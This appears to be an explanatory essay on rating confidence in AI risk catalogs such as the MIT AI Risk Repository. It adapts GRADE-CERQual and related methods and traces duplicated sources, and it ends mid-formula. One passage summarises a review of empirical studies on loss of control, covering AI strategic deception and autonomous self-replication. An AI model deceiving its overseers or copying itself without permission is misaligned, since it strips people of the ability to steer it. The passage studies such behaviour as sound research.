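# How much confidence expert-compiled catalogs of AI risks deserve

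## What AI risk catalogs contain and what a confidence rating measures

A catalog of AI risks is a published list or database of harms that artificial intelligence might cause, compiled from documents, experts, or both. Companies use catalogs to draw up risk registers, regulators to decide what developers must assess, and researchers to look for gaps in the literature. All of them can see from a catalog that someone has named a risk, but usually not how well supported it is.

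Suppose an editor at a news company is drawing up a risk register and opens the MIT AI Risk Repository, a free online database. Under "Misinformation" she finds the heading "Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality". The description says, as if it were established fact, that personalized AI-generated misinformation creates filter bubbles where people see only what fits their existing beliefs, and that this harms political life. She can't tell from the heading whether someone has measured this, a dozen authors each found it plausible, or one did and the others copied it. She ought to respond quite differently in each case.

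Health researchers have faced a version of this problem and developed GRADE-CERQual, a method for rating how much confidence a finding deserves when the evidence behind it is qualitative, such as interviews and observations. The method needs some changes to fit AI risks, and those changes depend on what a catalog contains.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The AI Risk Repository is a catalog compiled from other catalogs. Its compilers searched for documents that already sorted AI risks into categories (source frameworks) and copied those categories into one database, where each category or subcategory is an entry. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, released in August 2024, which had 777 risks from 43 frameworks, sorted into 23 subdomains. By March 2025, Slattery and colleagues had expanded it to 1,612 risks from 65 frameworks and added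 a 24th subdomain. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal *Patterns* on 30 March 2026, describes a version with 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

These totals are less exact than they look. The first 43 frameworks yielded about 18 entries each, while the nine added in April 2025 yielded about 600 in total, or nearly 70 each, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The averages differ because some authors divide risks more finely than others. According to the same announcement, about 200 categories were added in December 2025, but the published totals before and after differ by only 113. A broad category ("privacy risks") and a narrower one inside it (leaking sensitive information) both count toward the 1,725. So do 87 entries that Slattery and colleagues set aside when they classified risks by cause, because the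 text did not fit their definition of a risk. For instance, one framework had listed "governance - regulation" without describing how regulation was a risk.

Two classifications organize the entries. The Causal Taxonomy records whether a framework attributes a risk to people or to an AI system, whether it presents the harm as intended, and whether the harm arises before or after deployment. The Domain Taxonomy sorts entries by type of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The shares below come from the 2025 version.

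| Domain | Subdomains | Share of entries | Share of source frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 15% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 12% | 68% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 4% | 46% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 16% | 71% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 7% | 49% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | 19% | 76% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 26% | 75% |

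The percentages in this table measure how often frameworks include a subject and how finely they divide it. System safety has more than six times as many entries as misinformation, but this doesn't mean it is six times as dangerous or six times as well evidenced. In the 2026 version, the average framework covers just 8 of the 24 subdomains, and only 3% of frameworks mention AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could themselves be harmed. That figure could be low because the case for the risk is weak, because the topic is new, or because most authors considered it out of scope.

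The repository's subdomain numbers differ between the papers and the website. In both papers, 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, while the website reverses them, so it is safer to cite subdomains by name.

The word "evidence" can cause a more serious misreading. The database links each risk to its source and to "supporting evidence", which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* explains as quotes and page numbers. These show that a framework lists the risk, and they are useful for checking that the entry was copied correctly, but they don't show whether the harm has ever happened or ever will.

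In the 2025 version of their catalog, Slattery and colleagues write that inclusion "should not be interpreted as an endorsement of a risk's framing or significance". They do not argue for ranking any risk above another. In 2026 they add that they could not capture likelihood, severity, or interactions between risks.

Slattery and colleagues' advice on using the repository is somewhat inconsistent with these disclaimers. They recommend the taxonomies as an aid to resource allocation, and they suggest that regulators could aim training requirements at the 37% of risks attributed to human decisions and technical standards at the 42% attributed to AI systems. But those percentages are shares of entries, so a regulator who budgeted by them would be allocating resources according to how often people had written about each kind of risk. This matters in practice because, according to the MIT AI Risk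 Initiative, outside organizations have already built a controls framework, open-source risk tooling and a governance toolkit on this material.

Other catalogs draw on different material. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI (the most capable models) to inform the 2023 AI Safety Summit. IBM maintains a risk atlas based on prior research, real-world examples and experts. The paper describing it, *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), includes a separate category for AI agents. The AI Incident Database contains more than 3,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm.

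Reported incidents and predicted risks support different kinds of claims, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative tells users of its data to keep the two separate. A well-documented incident shows that something happened at least once, but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported or how many uses of the system caused no problems.

### GRADE-CERQual

A qualitative evidence synthesis is a systematic review of qualitative studies, which examine how people perceive and experience something, typically through interviews, focus groups or observation. Reviewers look for patterns across the studies and write up each pattern as a finding. Decision-makers then have to judge how far to rely on a finding, and for a long time they had no accepted method for doing so.

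The gap became pressing when a World Health Organization panel wanted to use such syntheses in a 2012 guideline on maternal and newborn health. Lewin, Glenton and colleagues (2015), in *Using Qualitative Evidence in Decision Making for Health and Social Interventions*, recount that the guideline's technical team needed a consistent and open way to record its doubts about each finding. Work on the approach began in 2010. Its name, GRADE-CERQual, combines GRADE, an existing system for rating evidence on whether treatments work, with an abbreviation of "Confidence in the Evidence from Reviews of Qualitative research".

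The first version had two components, methodological limitations and coherence. The developers tried it on five syntheses, collected feedback in 2013, and added two more components, relevance and adequacy of data. The definitions below follow *Applying GRADE-CERQual to qualitative evidence synthesis findings* (Lewin, Booth and colleagues, 2018). The two right-hand columns give the 2015 paper's ratings of two findings from a review of lay health workers, community members with some health training but no professional qualification.

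| Component | Definition | "Workers greatly appreciated incentives other than salary" (6 studies) | "Some unsalaried workers strongly wanted regular pay" (2 studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodological limitations | Concerns about the design or conduct of the studies behind the finding | Minor | Minor |
| Coherence | How clear and cogent the fit is between the data and the finding | Minor concerns | Minor concerns |
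| Adequacy of data | How rich and how plentiful the data are | Minor concerns: moderately rich data | Substantial concerns: thin data |
| Relevance | How far the studies apply to the people, subject and setting in the review question | Minor concerns: five countries on three continents | Moderate concerns: two settings, both in Africa |
| Overall confidence | | Moderate | Low |

Every finding starts at high confidence, and reviewers lower the rating when they have concerns. No formula converts the four judgments into the overall rating. In the left-hand case, the reviewers lowered the rating by one level because of four minor concerns taken together, but other reviewers might not have. Reviewers must give their reasons in writing so that anyone who disagrees can see where. Lewin and colleagues found that high confidence is hard to reach in many areas, so "moderate" is not necessarily a poor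 rating.

The four levels have fixed meanings:

- High: it is highly likely that the finding is a reasonable representation of the thing it describes.
- Moderate: it is likely.
- Low: it is possible.
- Very low: it is not clear whether the finding is a reasonable representation or not.

Lewin and colleagues say a finding is not a "reasonable representation" if it differs from reality so much that the difference might change how someone uses the finding in a decision. They concede that confidence lies on a continuum and that dividing it into four levels is somewhat arbitrary, but they argue that people can understand and check four levels.

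Dissemination bias has been under discussion as a possible fifth component for over a decade. It occurs when researchers publish selectively, so that a synthesis of the published studies gives a distorted picture. Weber, Toews and colleagues (2026), in *Non-dissemination in qualitative health research*, followed 1,123 conference abstracts and could find no full publication for 22.8% of them six to eight years later. A good deal of qualitative work therefore goes missing, but the study does not show that the missing work would have pointed in another direction, which bias requires. Catalogs of AI risks could be distorted in a similar way, because people who conclude that a risk is negligible have little reason to write a framework listing it.

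A strict user of GRADE-CERQual would have good reason not to apply it to AI risk catalogs. Lewin and colleagues designed the method for findings that rest on qualitative primary studies, and they rule out using it on quantitative or mixed data. Most source frameworks in an AI catalog instead contain arguments, literature reviews and sometimes analyses of incidents, and some of the best evidence on AI risks comes from experiments with numerical results.

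However, the questions behind the four components apply to almost any body of evidence, as does the practice of rating each finding separately and giving a reason for each downgrade. An assessor who applies them to AI risks is adapting GRADE-CERQual and should say so. The method doesn't rate a whole review, and that restriction carries over, so there is no single answer to how reliable the MIT repository is.

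### Probability, severity and confidence

Readers of risk catalogs tend to confuse probability, severity and confidence. Probability is how likely a harm is to happen over some period, severity is how bad it would be, and confidence is how likely a statement about the harm is to be right, given the evidence behind it. The words "likely" and "possible" in confidence levels add to the confusion because they sound like forecasts, but in GRADE-CERQual they describe the chance that a finding is accurate.

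In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) use "loss of control" for a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system's behavior. They reviewed 19 empirical studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, including strategic deception and autonomous replication (a system copying itself without human help). They judged whether each study's test measured the property it was supposed to measure, covered the property's full scope, and produced a result that would carry over to real deployment. If a study failed outright on any of these criteria, they classed its evidence as speculative. Overall, they judged loss of control to be "weakly plausible".

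Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not to estimate probability. They explicitly reject reading it as "unlikely", although most people would read it that way. Most of the eight properties showed some positive signs, often in artificial settings, and no study gave strong grounds for generalizing to the real world. Uuk and colleagues describe the consequences as potentially irreversible but give no numerical probability. Their label serves a similar purpose to a GRADE-CERQual rating, but the scales differ, so "weakly plausible" does not convert into "low confidence".

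Evidence may also be slow to improve for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the systems are. Uuk and colleagues point out that fully realistic tests of the most dangerous properties could be irresponsible to run, which limits what researchers can show. Someone who takes weak evidence as reassurance will therefore be most easily reassured about the harms that can't be tested safely. Uuk and colleagues' evidence also covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

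By contrast, decades of accident records firmly support the judgment that a fatal crash on any given scheduled flight is very unlikely and extremely severe. Loss of control of AI would also be a grave harm, but no estimate of its probability is reliable enough to quote.

Climate scientists faced the same confusion and responded by separating the terms. The IPCC's *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note*, written for the Fifth Assessment Report of the UN's climate panel, gives authors separate metrics for confidence and likelihood. Confidence in a finding depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how much it agrees. Likelihood is a probability. An author can then call an outcome very unlikely and separately state how solid that judgment is. Most AI risk catalogs have neither metric. A separate study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), did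 attempt to assess severity by having 272 experts rate the 24 subdomains over three survey rounds.

A low confidence rating reflects how weak the available knowledge is, not how well the assessors did their work. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends that any estimate of uncertainty include a description of the knowledge behind it and how strong that knowledge is, and treats this strength as distinct from the quality of the assessment. A careful team studying something nobody understands well should report weak knowledge, and readers would have reason to doubt the team if it didn't.

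Confidence also applies to a particular statement, and one catalog entry can contain several. The editor's entry on the information ecosystem contains at least two: that AI systems produce personalized misinformation, and that this misinformation weakens political processes. The first might deserve a high rating based on evidence that barely supports the second.

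## Turning a catalog entry into a statement that can be rated

The MIT repository has a subdomain called "False or misleading information". Nobody can say how much confidence that label deserves, because it isn't a claim. Someone could accept that false information exists and still doubt that AI systems produce much of it, or that believing it harms anyone. An assessor therefore has to write out the claim the label stands for before rating the risk.

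The description helps somewhat. Slattery and colleagues write that AI systems inadvertently produce or spread false information, which can give users inaccurate beliefs and undermine their autonomy. They also write that people who act on false beliefs can suffer physical, emotional or material harm. But that is true of false beliefs from any source, so the reader has to work out how a chatbot's answer would lead to harm.

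In their guidance on GRADE-CERQual, Lewin and colleagues treat a missing link of this kind as a fault in how a finding is written. One draft finding stated that some parents wanted more information about childhood vaccination and others wanted less, and that parents' acceptance of vaccination varied. In the improved version, parents who had accepted vaccination typically wanted less information, and those who questioned or refused it typically wanted more. Lewin and colleagues thought another draft, "Women reported being beaten by health workers," had too little detail to be understood. Their replacement adds that the violence happened during childbirth and names the acts women reported most often.

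### How reviewers misuse the method

Health researchers get this step wrong too. *The use of GRADE-CERQual in qualitative evidence synthesis* (2023) reports on an August 2020 search for every publication that mentioned the method. The team, led by members of the group that coordinates GRADE-CERQual, found 233 reviews that had applied the four-component version, nearly all in health research, and judged that 97 of them (42%) had seriously misapplied it.

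| Misapplication | Number of reviews |
|---|---|
| Rating findings that combined qualitative and quantitative data | 43 |
| Using the method to appraise the quality of individual studies | 19 |
| Rating all the findings together, or the review as a whole | 13 |
| Using the method as an appraisal or reporting tool for the review itself | 11 |
| Rating findings from a quantitative review | 11 |

The evaluators then compared the other 136 reviews with the published guidance and had concerns about all but eleven. Fourteen appeared to have rated themes instead of findings, and gave no summary, only a label of three to five words, much like the catalog entry "False or misleading information." Some reviewers assigned levels of concern to single studies and counted them up, or invented their own scoring rules, which the evaluators criticized as false precision.

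These numbers measure how closely reviewers followed the guidance, not whether their ratings were right. The evaluators were judging the use of their own method, though none assessed a review they had co-written. Six of the eleven clean reviews came from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews in health, and all six had a member of the coordinating group as a co-author or mentor. The guidance may be hard to follow without help, or the evaluators may have favored work done their way.

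### Five claims in one description

A risk description can bundle together five kinds of claim: that a mechanism exists, that harm has occurred, that the harm is growing, how large it is, and that it ought to count as harm. They need different evidence. An assessor can separate them as follows:

1. Copy the full description and find the passage in the source framework that it came from.
2. Write down each step between the AI system and the harm. Here, the system gives a false answer, a user believes it, the user acts on it, and someone ends up worse off.
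3. Replace every "can", "may" and "could" with a statement about what has happened, how often, or how likely it is. "AI can mislead people" is true if it has misled one person once, so it is almost impossible to get wrong and tells a risk manager very little.
4. Write one sentence for each kind of claim. If the source makes no claim of some kind, record that and don't invent one on its behalf.

Applying these steps to the entry "False or misleading information" produces the sentences below. They are candidates for testing, and some add claims about growth or size that are not in the original description.

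| Kind of claim | Rewritten claim | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism exists | AI systems give false answers that nobody intended, and some users believe them and act on them | GRADE-CERQual |
| Harm has occurred | At least one person has been injured, lost money or suffered distress after acting on such an answer | Checking documented cases |
| The harm is growing | Such harm was more frequent per million conversations in 2026 than in 2024 | GRADE for past trends, forecasting for future ones |
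| The harm is a certain size | Among adults who ask a chatbot for medical advice, false answers raise the share who delay necessary treatment by a stated number of percentage points | GRADE |
| It ought to count as harm | Giving someone a false belief wrongs them even if they never act on it | Argument |

Interviews and observation suit the claim about a mechanism because they can show how a person came to trust a wrong answer and what they did next. Lewin and colleagues advise that when a finding proposes a pathway, its rating should reflect the evidence for the pathway itself. Ample proof that chatbots make mistakes would therefore not be enough, since users might notice the mistakes or ignore them. The assessor could rate each link separately, but Lewin and colleagues caution that too many small findings become useless to readers, while a few broad ones hide differences between settings.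 A reasonable compromise is to split the pathway where the evidence for one link is much better than for the next.

They also advise leaving out details that the claim doesn't depend on. They cut a list of African countries from a finding about health workers' workloads, because naming countries can suggest that a finding applies only there. By the same reasoning, the name of a particular chatbot belongs in the sentence only if the claim is about that chatbot.

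Whether harm has occurred is usually a simpler question. One court record of a lawyer fined for citing cases that a chatbot invented would settle it without a rating scale, provided the record is genuine and the chatbot was the source. *Occupational Therapy Within Integrated Community Care Systems*, a 2026 review, matches its methods to its claims in a similar way. The reviewers applied GRADE-CERQual to qualitative findings and GRADE to measured outcomes, and used neither for policy arrangements that they could read directly from documents.

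Growth is harder to establish because it takes comparable counts from two periods, and a rise in reported cases may only mean that more people are using chatbots or that journalists are looking harder. If the claim is about the future, the assessor needs a forecast with a date and a checkable outcome, such as a 30% probability that a named regulator will record more than 100 cases in 2028.

Claims about the size of an effect should be rated with GRADE, the older system for quantitative evidence. Reviewers using it consider risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. Evidence from randomized trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies starts with a low one. An experiment that randomly assigned people to accurate or inaccurate medical answers would therefore start at high. A comparison of chatbot users with non-users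 would start at low, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

GRADE has already been used outside health research. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) applies it in a review of methods for sending each input only to the parts of an AI system that it needs. Descriptive findings start at high certainty. Claims that one approach outperforms another start at low certainty because they rest on observational comparisons with baselines that researchers chose themselves. All the performance claims ended up at low or very low certainty.

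For the value claim, research might show that people with false beliefs make choices they would otherwise reject, but it can't establish whether a false belief is a harm when nothing bad follows from it. An assessor should set out the reasons on each side, say who decided whether to count it as a harm, and leave the confidence column blank. Although the value claim comes last in the table, it is best to do this before rating the claims about occurrence, growth and size, because the number of people harmed could be far larger if merely holding a false belief counts as harm than if only injuries and financial losses count.

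Some entries are too vague to rate as written. Slattery and colleagues could not classify "damage to political and economic institutions" by cause because it was too broad. An assessor who expands a phrase like that into a testable sentence has largely written a new claim, and should say so. Lewin and colleagues expect rating another team's synthesis to be difficult and slow even with clearer material, partly because summarizing its findings requires interpretation. They recommend that at least two people discuss each rating.

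### Sources that contain arguments instead of data

The most serious objection to rating AI risks with GRADE-CERQual is that most source frameworks contain arguments and literature reviews, not qualitative studies. If twenty frameworks assert that chatbots undermine autonomy, a reviewer might record plentiful data even though nobody has observed any users. The resulting rating of "moderate" confidence would look the same as one based on fifteen interview studies, so readers would find it more credible than they should.

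The repository's selection rules make the problem worse. Slattery and colleagues looked for documents that mainly proposed a classification of risks and excluded those about only one category. Both rules would exclude a careful interview study of how people come to believe a chatbot's false answers. The catalog's sources are therefore good evidence of how authors classify risks but often much weaker evidence that the risks are real.

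Other health researchers have had to deal with sources like these. JBI (formerly the Joanna Briggs Institute), a research organization at the University of Adelaide, has published guidance on reviewing text and opinion since 2004. Pearson, Jordan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Systematic reviews of textual evidence* that such material can inform decisions where research is lacking, though they acknowledge that methods for synthesizing it are still relatively new.

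JBI's *Checklist for textual evidence* (2020) gives reviewers six questions to ask about an expert opinion. Reviewers ask who holds the opinion, whether that person has standing in the field, and whether the opinion serves the people affected or some professional, financial or political interest. They then ask whether the author defends the conclusion logically, refers to existing literature, and justifies any disagreement with it. For the question about logic, JBI points to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a claim needs grounds and a reason why those grounds support it.

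Under JBI's *Textual evidence synthesis*, reviewers copy out each conclusion word for word, along with the argument for it. They rate the conclusion as unequivocal, credible or not supported, and leave unsupported conclusions out of the synthesis. This would be a useful filter for an AI catalog. It would exclude a claim that AI misinformation will destroy trust in elections if no reason or source were given, however many frameworks repeated it. However, JBI's "credible" means that a conclusion is plausible in light of the author's own text and theory, so a credible conclusion can still be wrong about the world.

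JBI also has a four-level confidence scale, ConQual. Munn, Porritt and colleagues (2014) designed it for qualitative research and suggested in *Establishing confidence in the output of qualitative research synthesis* that it might extend to text and opinion. According to JBI's *ConQual 'Summary of Findings'*, qualitative studies start at high and expert opinion at low. Reviewers then ask five questions about how the authors conducted their research. Four or five "yes" answers leave the rating unchanged, two or three lower it by one level, and one or none lowers it by two.

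Three of those questions are about whether the research methodology suits the research question, the data collection and the analysis. An essay has no research methodology, so it can get at most two "yes" answers, and its rating falls from low to very low before anyone assesses its argument. If an assessor applied ConQual to an AI catalog this way, every claim that rested on argument alone would get the same rating.

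Schouten, Bramer and colleagues (2026) plan to get around this in *Expert perspectives on the nociplastic pain descriptor*, a review of what experts think of the term "nociplastic". The term describes pain that arises from altered processing of pain signals without clear evidence of tissue damage or nerve disease. The reviewers will drop the five questions, since opinion papers have no research method to ask about, and will start the rating at high because expert writing is the best source for their question.

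Their reasoning applies to some claims in AI catalogs. Expert writing is also the best source for a claim such as "researchers disagree about what counts as manipulation by a chatbot", so its rating could start at high. Expert writing is a poor source for "chatbots have led patients to delay treatment", and if only arguments support that claim, its rating should start at low. An assessor who starts a rating at low for this reason shouldn't lower it again for the same weakness, a kind of double counting that Lewin and colleagues warn against.

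Simon Lewin, the lead author of the GRADE-CERQual guidance, has helped extend the method to less conventional sources. *Assessing unConventional Evidence (ACE) tool* (Lewin, Langlois and colleagues, 2024) provides eleven criteria for judging material such as program reports and press releases, which rarely describe explicit research methods. Users check, among other things, where the information came from, whether it supports the conclusions, and whether the writers declare their interests. In one example, a press release about a phone app for registering births in Ghana raised serious concerns, partly because its writers said too little about their sources and nothing about limitations. Lewin and colleagues explain that these judgments can supply the methodological limitations component of GRADE-CERQual, and that two reviews for a World Health Organization guideline used an earlier version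 of the tool this way.

This weakens the objection but does not fully answer it. Lewin and colleagues built the ACE tool for sources that are generally descriptive rather than analytic. It would suit a company's account of an AI incident better than a theoretical paper about future AI systems, which is neither descriptive nor based on experience. They also piloted it in only three evidence syntheses, all in health. JBI's questions about logic and literature fit theoretical papers better.

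An assessor can keep most of GRADE-CERQual's procedure but can't claim to have followed the method faithfully. *Minimum criteria for fidelity to the GRADE-CERQual approach* sets five conditions, and four pose no difficulty for AI risks: define confidence consistently, consider all four components, rate each finding on the four-level scale, and record the reasons in a table traceable to the sources. The remaining condition is to use the official definitions, which assume studies that collected data. An assessor who reads "data" as "the reasons an author gives" has changed those definitions, so a resulting "moderate" rating isn't comparable with one in a health review.

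Waiting for an approved alternative isn't practical. Lizarondo, Loveday and colleagues (2025) note in *Systems for assessing the certainty or confidence of evidence in healthcare* that even health researchers have no universally agreed system for assessing confidence in reviews that combine quantitative and qualitative evidence.

### Earlier uses on AI

Single searches of PubMed, a large preprint server and the open web found no published use of GRADE-CERQual on an AI risk catalog, but they could have missed one. They did find a group of health care reviews about how people regard AI, which the method fits without adaptation because the underlying studies are qualitative.

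Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, combined 25 studies with 528 participants. Patients worried about data breaches, unreliable diagnoses, less personal contact with doctors, unclear responsibility for mistakes, unequal access, and the replacement of health workers. Several of these worries also appear as risks in AI catalogs, but a confidence rating for the worry does not apply to the risk. A high rating for "patients worry about data breaches", for example, would not show how often breaches happen. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of the concerns are based on facts, but interviews with patients can't establish that. *Nurses' Attitudes and Experiences With Generative AI in Clinical Practice*, a November 2026 review of 13 studies, is likewise about perceptions and experiences.

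*Exploring Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, a 2026 review of the views of doctors and other clinicians, shows how much the wording of a finding matters. The reviewers gave high confidence to the finding that clinicians perceive AI as an assistant that could relieve them of certain tasks. This finding is about what clinicians think, so the eight studies of clinicians' views behind it are the right kind of evidence. Another finding, rated low on the basis of two studies, is that AI "may negatively impact the clinician-patient relationship". This is a claim about AI's effects, and testing it would require studies of consultations with and without AI. The two studies could support a sentence beginning "Some clinicians expect".

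## Tracing sources and finding duplicates

In the 2025 version of the MIT repository, 16% of the source frameworks, or about ten documents, mention the risk that the news editor looked up, "Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality". That is substantial support if ten teams examined the question separately, but it counts as only one source if nine copied the tenth. An assessor therefore has to find out where each document got the claim and count only independent sources, meaning those whose support for the claim doesn't derive from another source in the count.

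### How citation can make a weak claim look strong

Many medical papers on inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, stated that patients' muscle fibers produce β amyloid, the protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibers. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced this belief through the English-language papers in PubMed, an index of medical research. He found 242 papers that discussed it, with 675 citations among them.

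Very few of those papers contained relevant experiments. Four reported data supporting the belief, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably described mostly the same data. Six others reported data that weakened or contradicted it. Three of these, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients, 28 of whom had no affected muscle fibers. Yet the four favorable papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these experiments.

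The claim spread mostly through review articles. Greenberg counted the chains of citations between papers and found that 95% passed through four reviews by a single research group, none of which contained new data on the question. Nobody rebutted the six unfavorable papers, and later authors mostly ignored them. As authors cited one another, they also began to state a related hypothesis, that the protein builds up before other damage appears, as fact. Nine of the 37 citations given to support it were to papers that didn't address it.

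Greenberg showed that the belief had much less support than readers would assume, but he ran no experiments, so he did not show that it was false. A study of one belief also can't show how common the problem is, though researchers have found parts of the same pattern elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes heavy mutual citation among 51 studies of lung surgery for patients whose cancer had spread, while a paper that questioned whether the surgery worked received two citations. According to *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*, five of the six most-cited authors on swimming pools and childhood asthma worked in the same research group.

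No one seems to have published a comparable trace of an AI risk claim, but the conditions for the same pattern exist. Slattery and colleagues count 27 narrative or systematic reviews among the 65 documents in the 2025 version, and reviews repeat earlier work by design. The compilers also found 13 of their first 43 documents by following citations to or from documents they had already selected. Citations therefore connect many of the frameworks, but only a trace would show whether a particular claim spread through those citations.

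### Tracing a claim to its first support

An assessor can trace a claim in five steps:

1. List every document behind the claim. Filter the database by subdomain, then keep only the documents that make the claim as the assessor has worded it. Count documents, not entries.
2. Find the relevant passage in each document and open whatever it cites. Keep going until the trail reaches data, a documented incident or an original argument.
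3. Copy out the wording at each stage, to see whether "may" has become "does".
4. Merge documents that rest on the same support. These include successive versions, follow-ups by the same team that add nothing new, and documents that cite the same earlier work and offer nothing else.
5. Count what remains.

Some citation trails will end without reaching any support. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, which traced claims about food and water through thousands of documents, distinguishes trails where the last document makes the claim but cites nothing for it from trails where the last document doesn't make the claim at all. An assessor should record which kind it is, since an author who gives no citation might still have a good argument, while a citation to a paper that never made the claim is an error.

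Keeping these records in a standard form would save later assessors from repeating the work. *Micropublications* proposes a data model for this purpose that lets authors cite individual claims and readers trace each one to the data and methods behind it.

The description in the editor's entry is worded as established fact, and it can be partly traced through the repository's documentation. To explain how they sorted risks, Slattery and colleagues reproduce a passage from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. The passage makes a similar but weaker claim, that misinformation from language technologies "may amplify distrust and undermine society's shared epistemology", and cites two works.

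The repository's version omits the "may". The compilers may not have exaggerated, because they considered many frameworks when writing their descriptions, and another might contain a stronger version of the claim. The next step would be to check whether either of the two works that Weidinger and colleagues cite has data on language models.

Tracing can also recover information that a catalog has dropped. Weidinger and colleagues labeled ten of their 20 risks "observed" and the other ten, including overreliance on human-like AI systems, "anticipated". The repository has a subdomain for overreliance, but its taxonomy doesn't include these labels. Labels from 2022 may well be out of date, but an assessor can use them to see which risks were predictions when the paper listed them.

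### Document families in the MIT repository

Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that merely discuss other people's frameworks, which removes the most obvious repeats. But a framework that rearranges old risks can still be included, as can a team's new version of its own framework. Their 2026 paper refers at one point to "1,725 distinct risks", but some of the entries are near copies, according to their own records.

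In the clearest case, the repository includes a 2021 preprint, a 2022 conference paper and a 2023 preprint by Weidinger's team as three separate frameworks. Slattery and colleagues noticed that the three contained "near-identical risks" and used the wording of the 2021 and 2023 papers to help interpret the categories in the 2022 one. That was a sensible way to sort entries, but anyone who counts frameworks to measure support could count one team's opinion three times.

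The 2022 paper also supplied the starting scheme for the repository's Domain Taxonomy. The compilers chose it because it was unusually comprehensive and, with its companion papers, among the most cited work in their review. Its six areas of risk became six of the seven domains, with new names and some changes to their contents. The seventh, on system safety, collects risks that did not fit those six. The close match between the Weidinger papers and the repository's categories is therefore not independent confirmation of either. The same is true of the Causal Taxonomy, which the compilers adapted from a 2016 paper by Roman Yampolskiy that is also one of their source frameworks.

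At least four more families are visible in the list of 65 documents:

| Family | Documents | What to check before merging |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | 2021, 2022 and 2023 papers | Does the 2023 paper add evidence for the claim? |
| International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio | 2024 interim report and 2025 final report | Did the final report keep, change or drop the claim? |
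| AI safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit | Version 0.5 (2024) and version 1.0 (2025) | Did the definition of the hazard change? |
| Wirtz and colleagues, on AI governance | 2020 and 2022 papers | Do both rely on the same literature for the claim? |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, on catastrophic risks | 2022 and 2023 papers | Do both make the same argument for the claim? |

Merging all five families would turn 11 documents into five and reduce the total from 65 to 59. That makes little difference to the repository as a whole, but it can matter a lot for a single claim. If all three Weidinger papers and both versions of the International AI Safety Report are among the ten or so documents behind the editor's entry, merging would leave about seven.

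The assessor should decide claim by claim whether two papers count as one source, because papers by the same team can share an argument about privacy but have separate evidence about cyberattacks. If two versions count as one source, it is best to read the later one, since the team may have found new evidence or changed its mind.

Other families are harder to spot. A 2023 survey by Deng and colleagues lists an H. Sun and a Z. Zhang among its co-authors, and two other documents in the repository, both from Tsinghua University, have first authors with those surnames. Both surnames are common, so the assessor would have to compare full author lists. Two UK government papers may also be related. The repository contained a 2023 paper on frontier AI from the Government Office for Science and, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, later added the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's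 discussion paper on the same subject from the same year.

The MIT repository now draws on two other catalogs: that discussion paper and IBM's AI Risk Atlas. A company that finds the same risk in IBM's atlas and in the repository has learned nothing new from the second listing unless another framework in the repository also includes it.

### People who appear more than once

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the expert survey published in June 2026, is not fully independent of the repository. Its 188 authors include six of the repository's ten: Alexander Saeri, Jess Graham, Michael Noetel, Peter Slattery, Stephen Casper and Neil Thompson. All of them except Casper belonged to the core team that ran the survey.

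Comparing names and affiliations also turns up three people who were first authors of source frameworks and are authors of the survey:

- Scott McLean of the University of the Sunshine Coast, who led a systematic review of risks from artificial general intelligence.
- Rokas Gipiškis of AI Standards Lab, who led a report on risk sources and risk management measures.
- Eli Sherman of Credo AI, who led a proposal for disclosing risks before deployment. The repository's list misspells his name as "Sherma".

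There may be a fourth. The MIT AI Risk Initiative credits one of the frameworks added in December 2025 to "Chin", without a first name. The survey's authors include a Ze Shen Chin, but its acknowledgements also thank an April Chin for taking part, so the surname doesn't identify the framework's author. The surnames Sharma, Sun and Zhang also appear in both lists, but with different affiliations, so they probably belong to different people.

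The repository also shares an author with one of its own sources. Risto Uuk, the lead author of the loss-of-control review, co-wrote the repository and is the first author of one of its source frameworks, a 2025 taxonomy of systemic risks.

The overlap between panelists and framework authors is not improper. The survey team invited people partly for their publications, and people who publish on AI risk are the ones likely to have written a framework. The true overlap could be smaller or larger than the names suggest, because the author list doesn't show exactly who was on the panel. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* states that "many" of its authors took part as experts, and some other panelists chose to remain anonymous.

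The panel's results don't independently support the repository's list of risks, though, because the organizers gave panelists the repository's 24 subdomains and definitions before asking for ratings. But the panel's severity ratings are new judgments, since the repository doesn't rate severity.

### Measuring overlap

When several catalogs cite some of the same sources, a measure called the corrected covered area shows how much they overlap. Researchers use it to compare systematic reviews, and it works equally well for catalogs:

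Corrected covered area = (N − r) / (rc − r)

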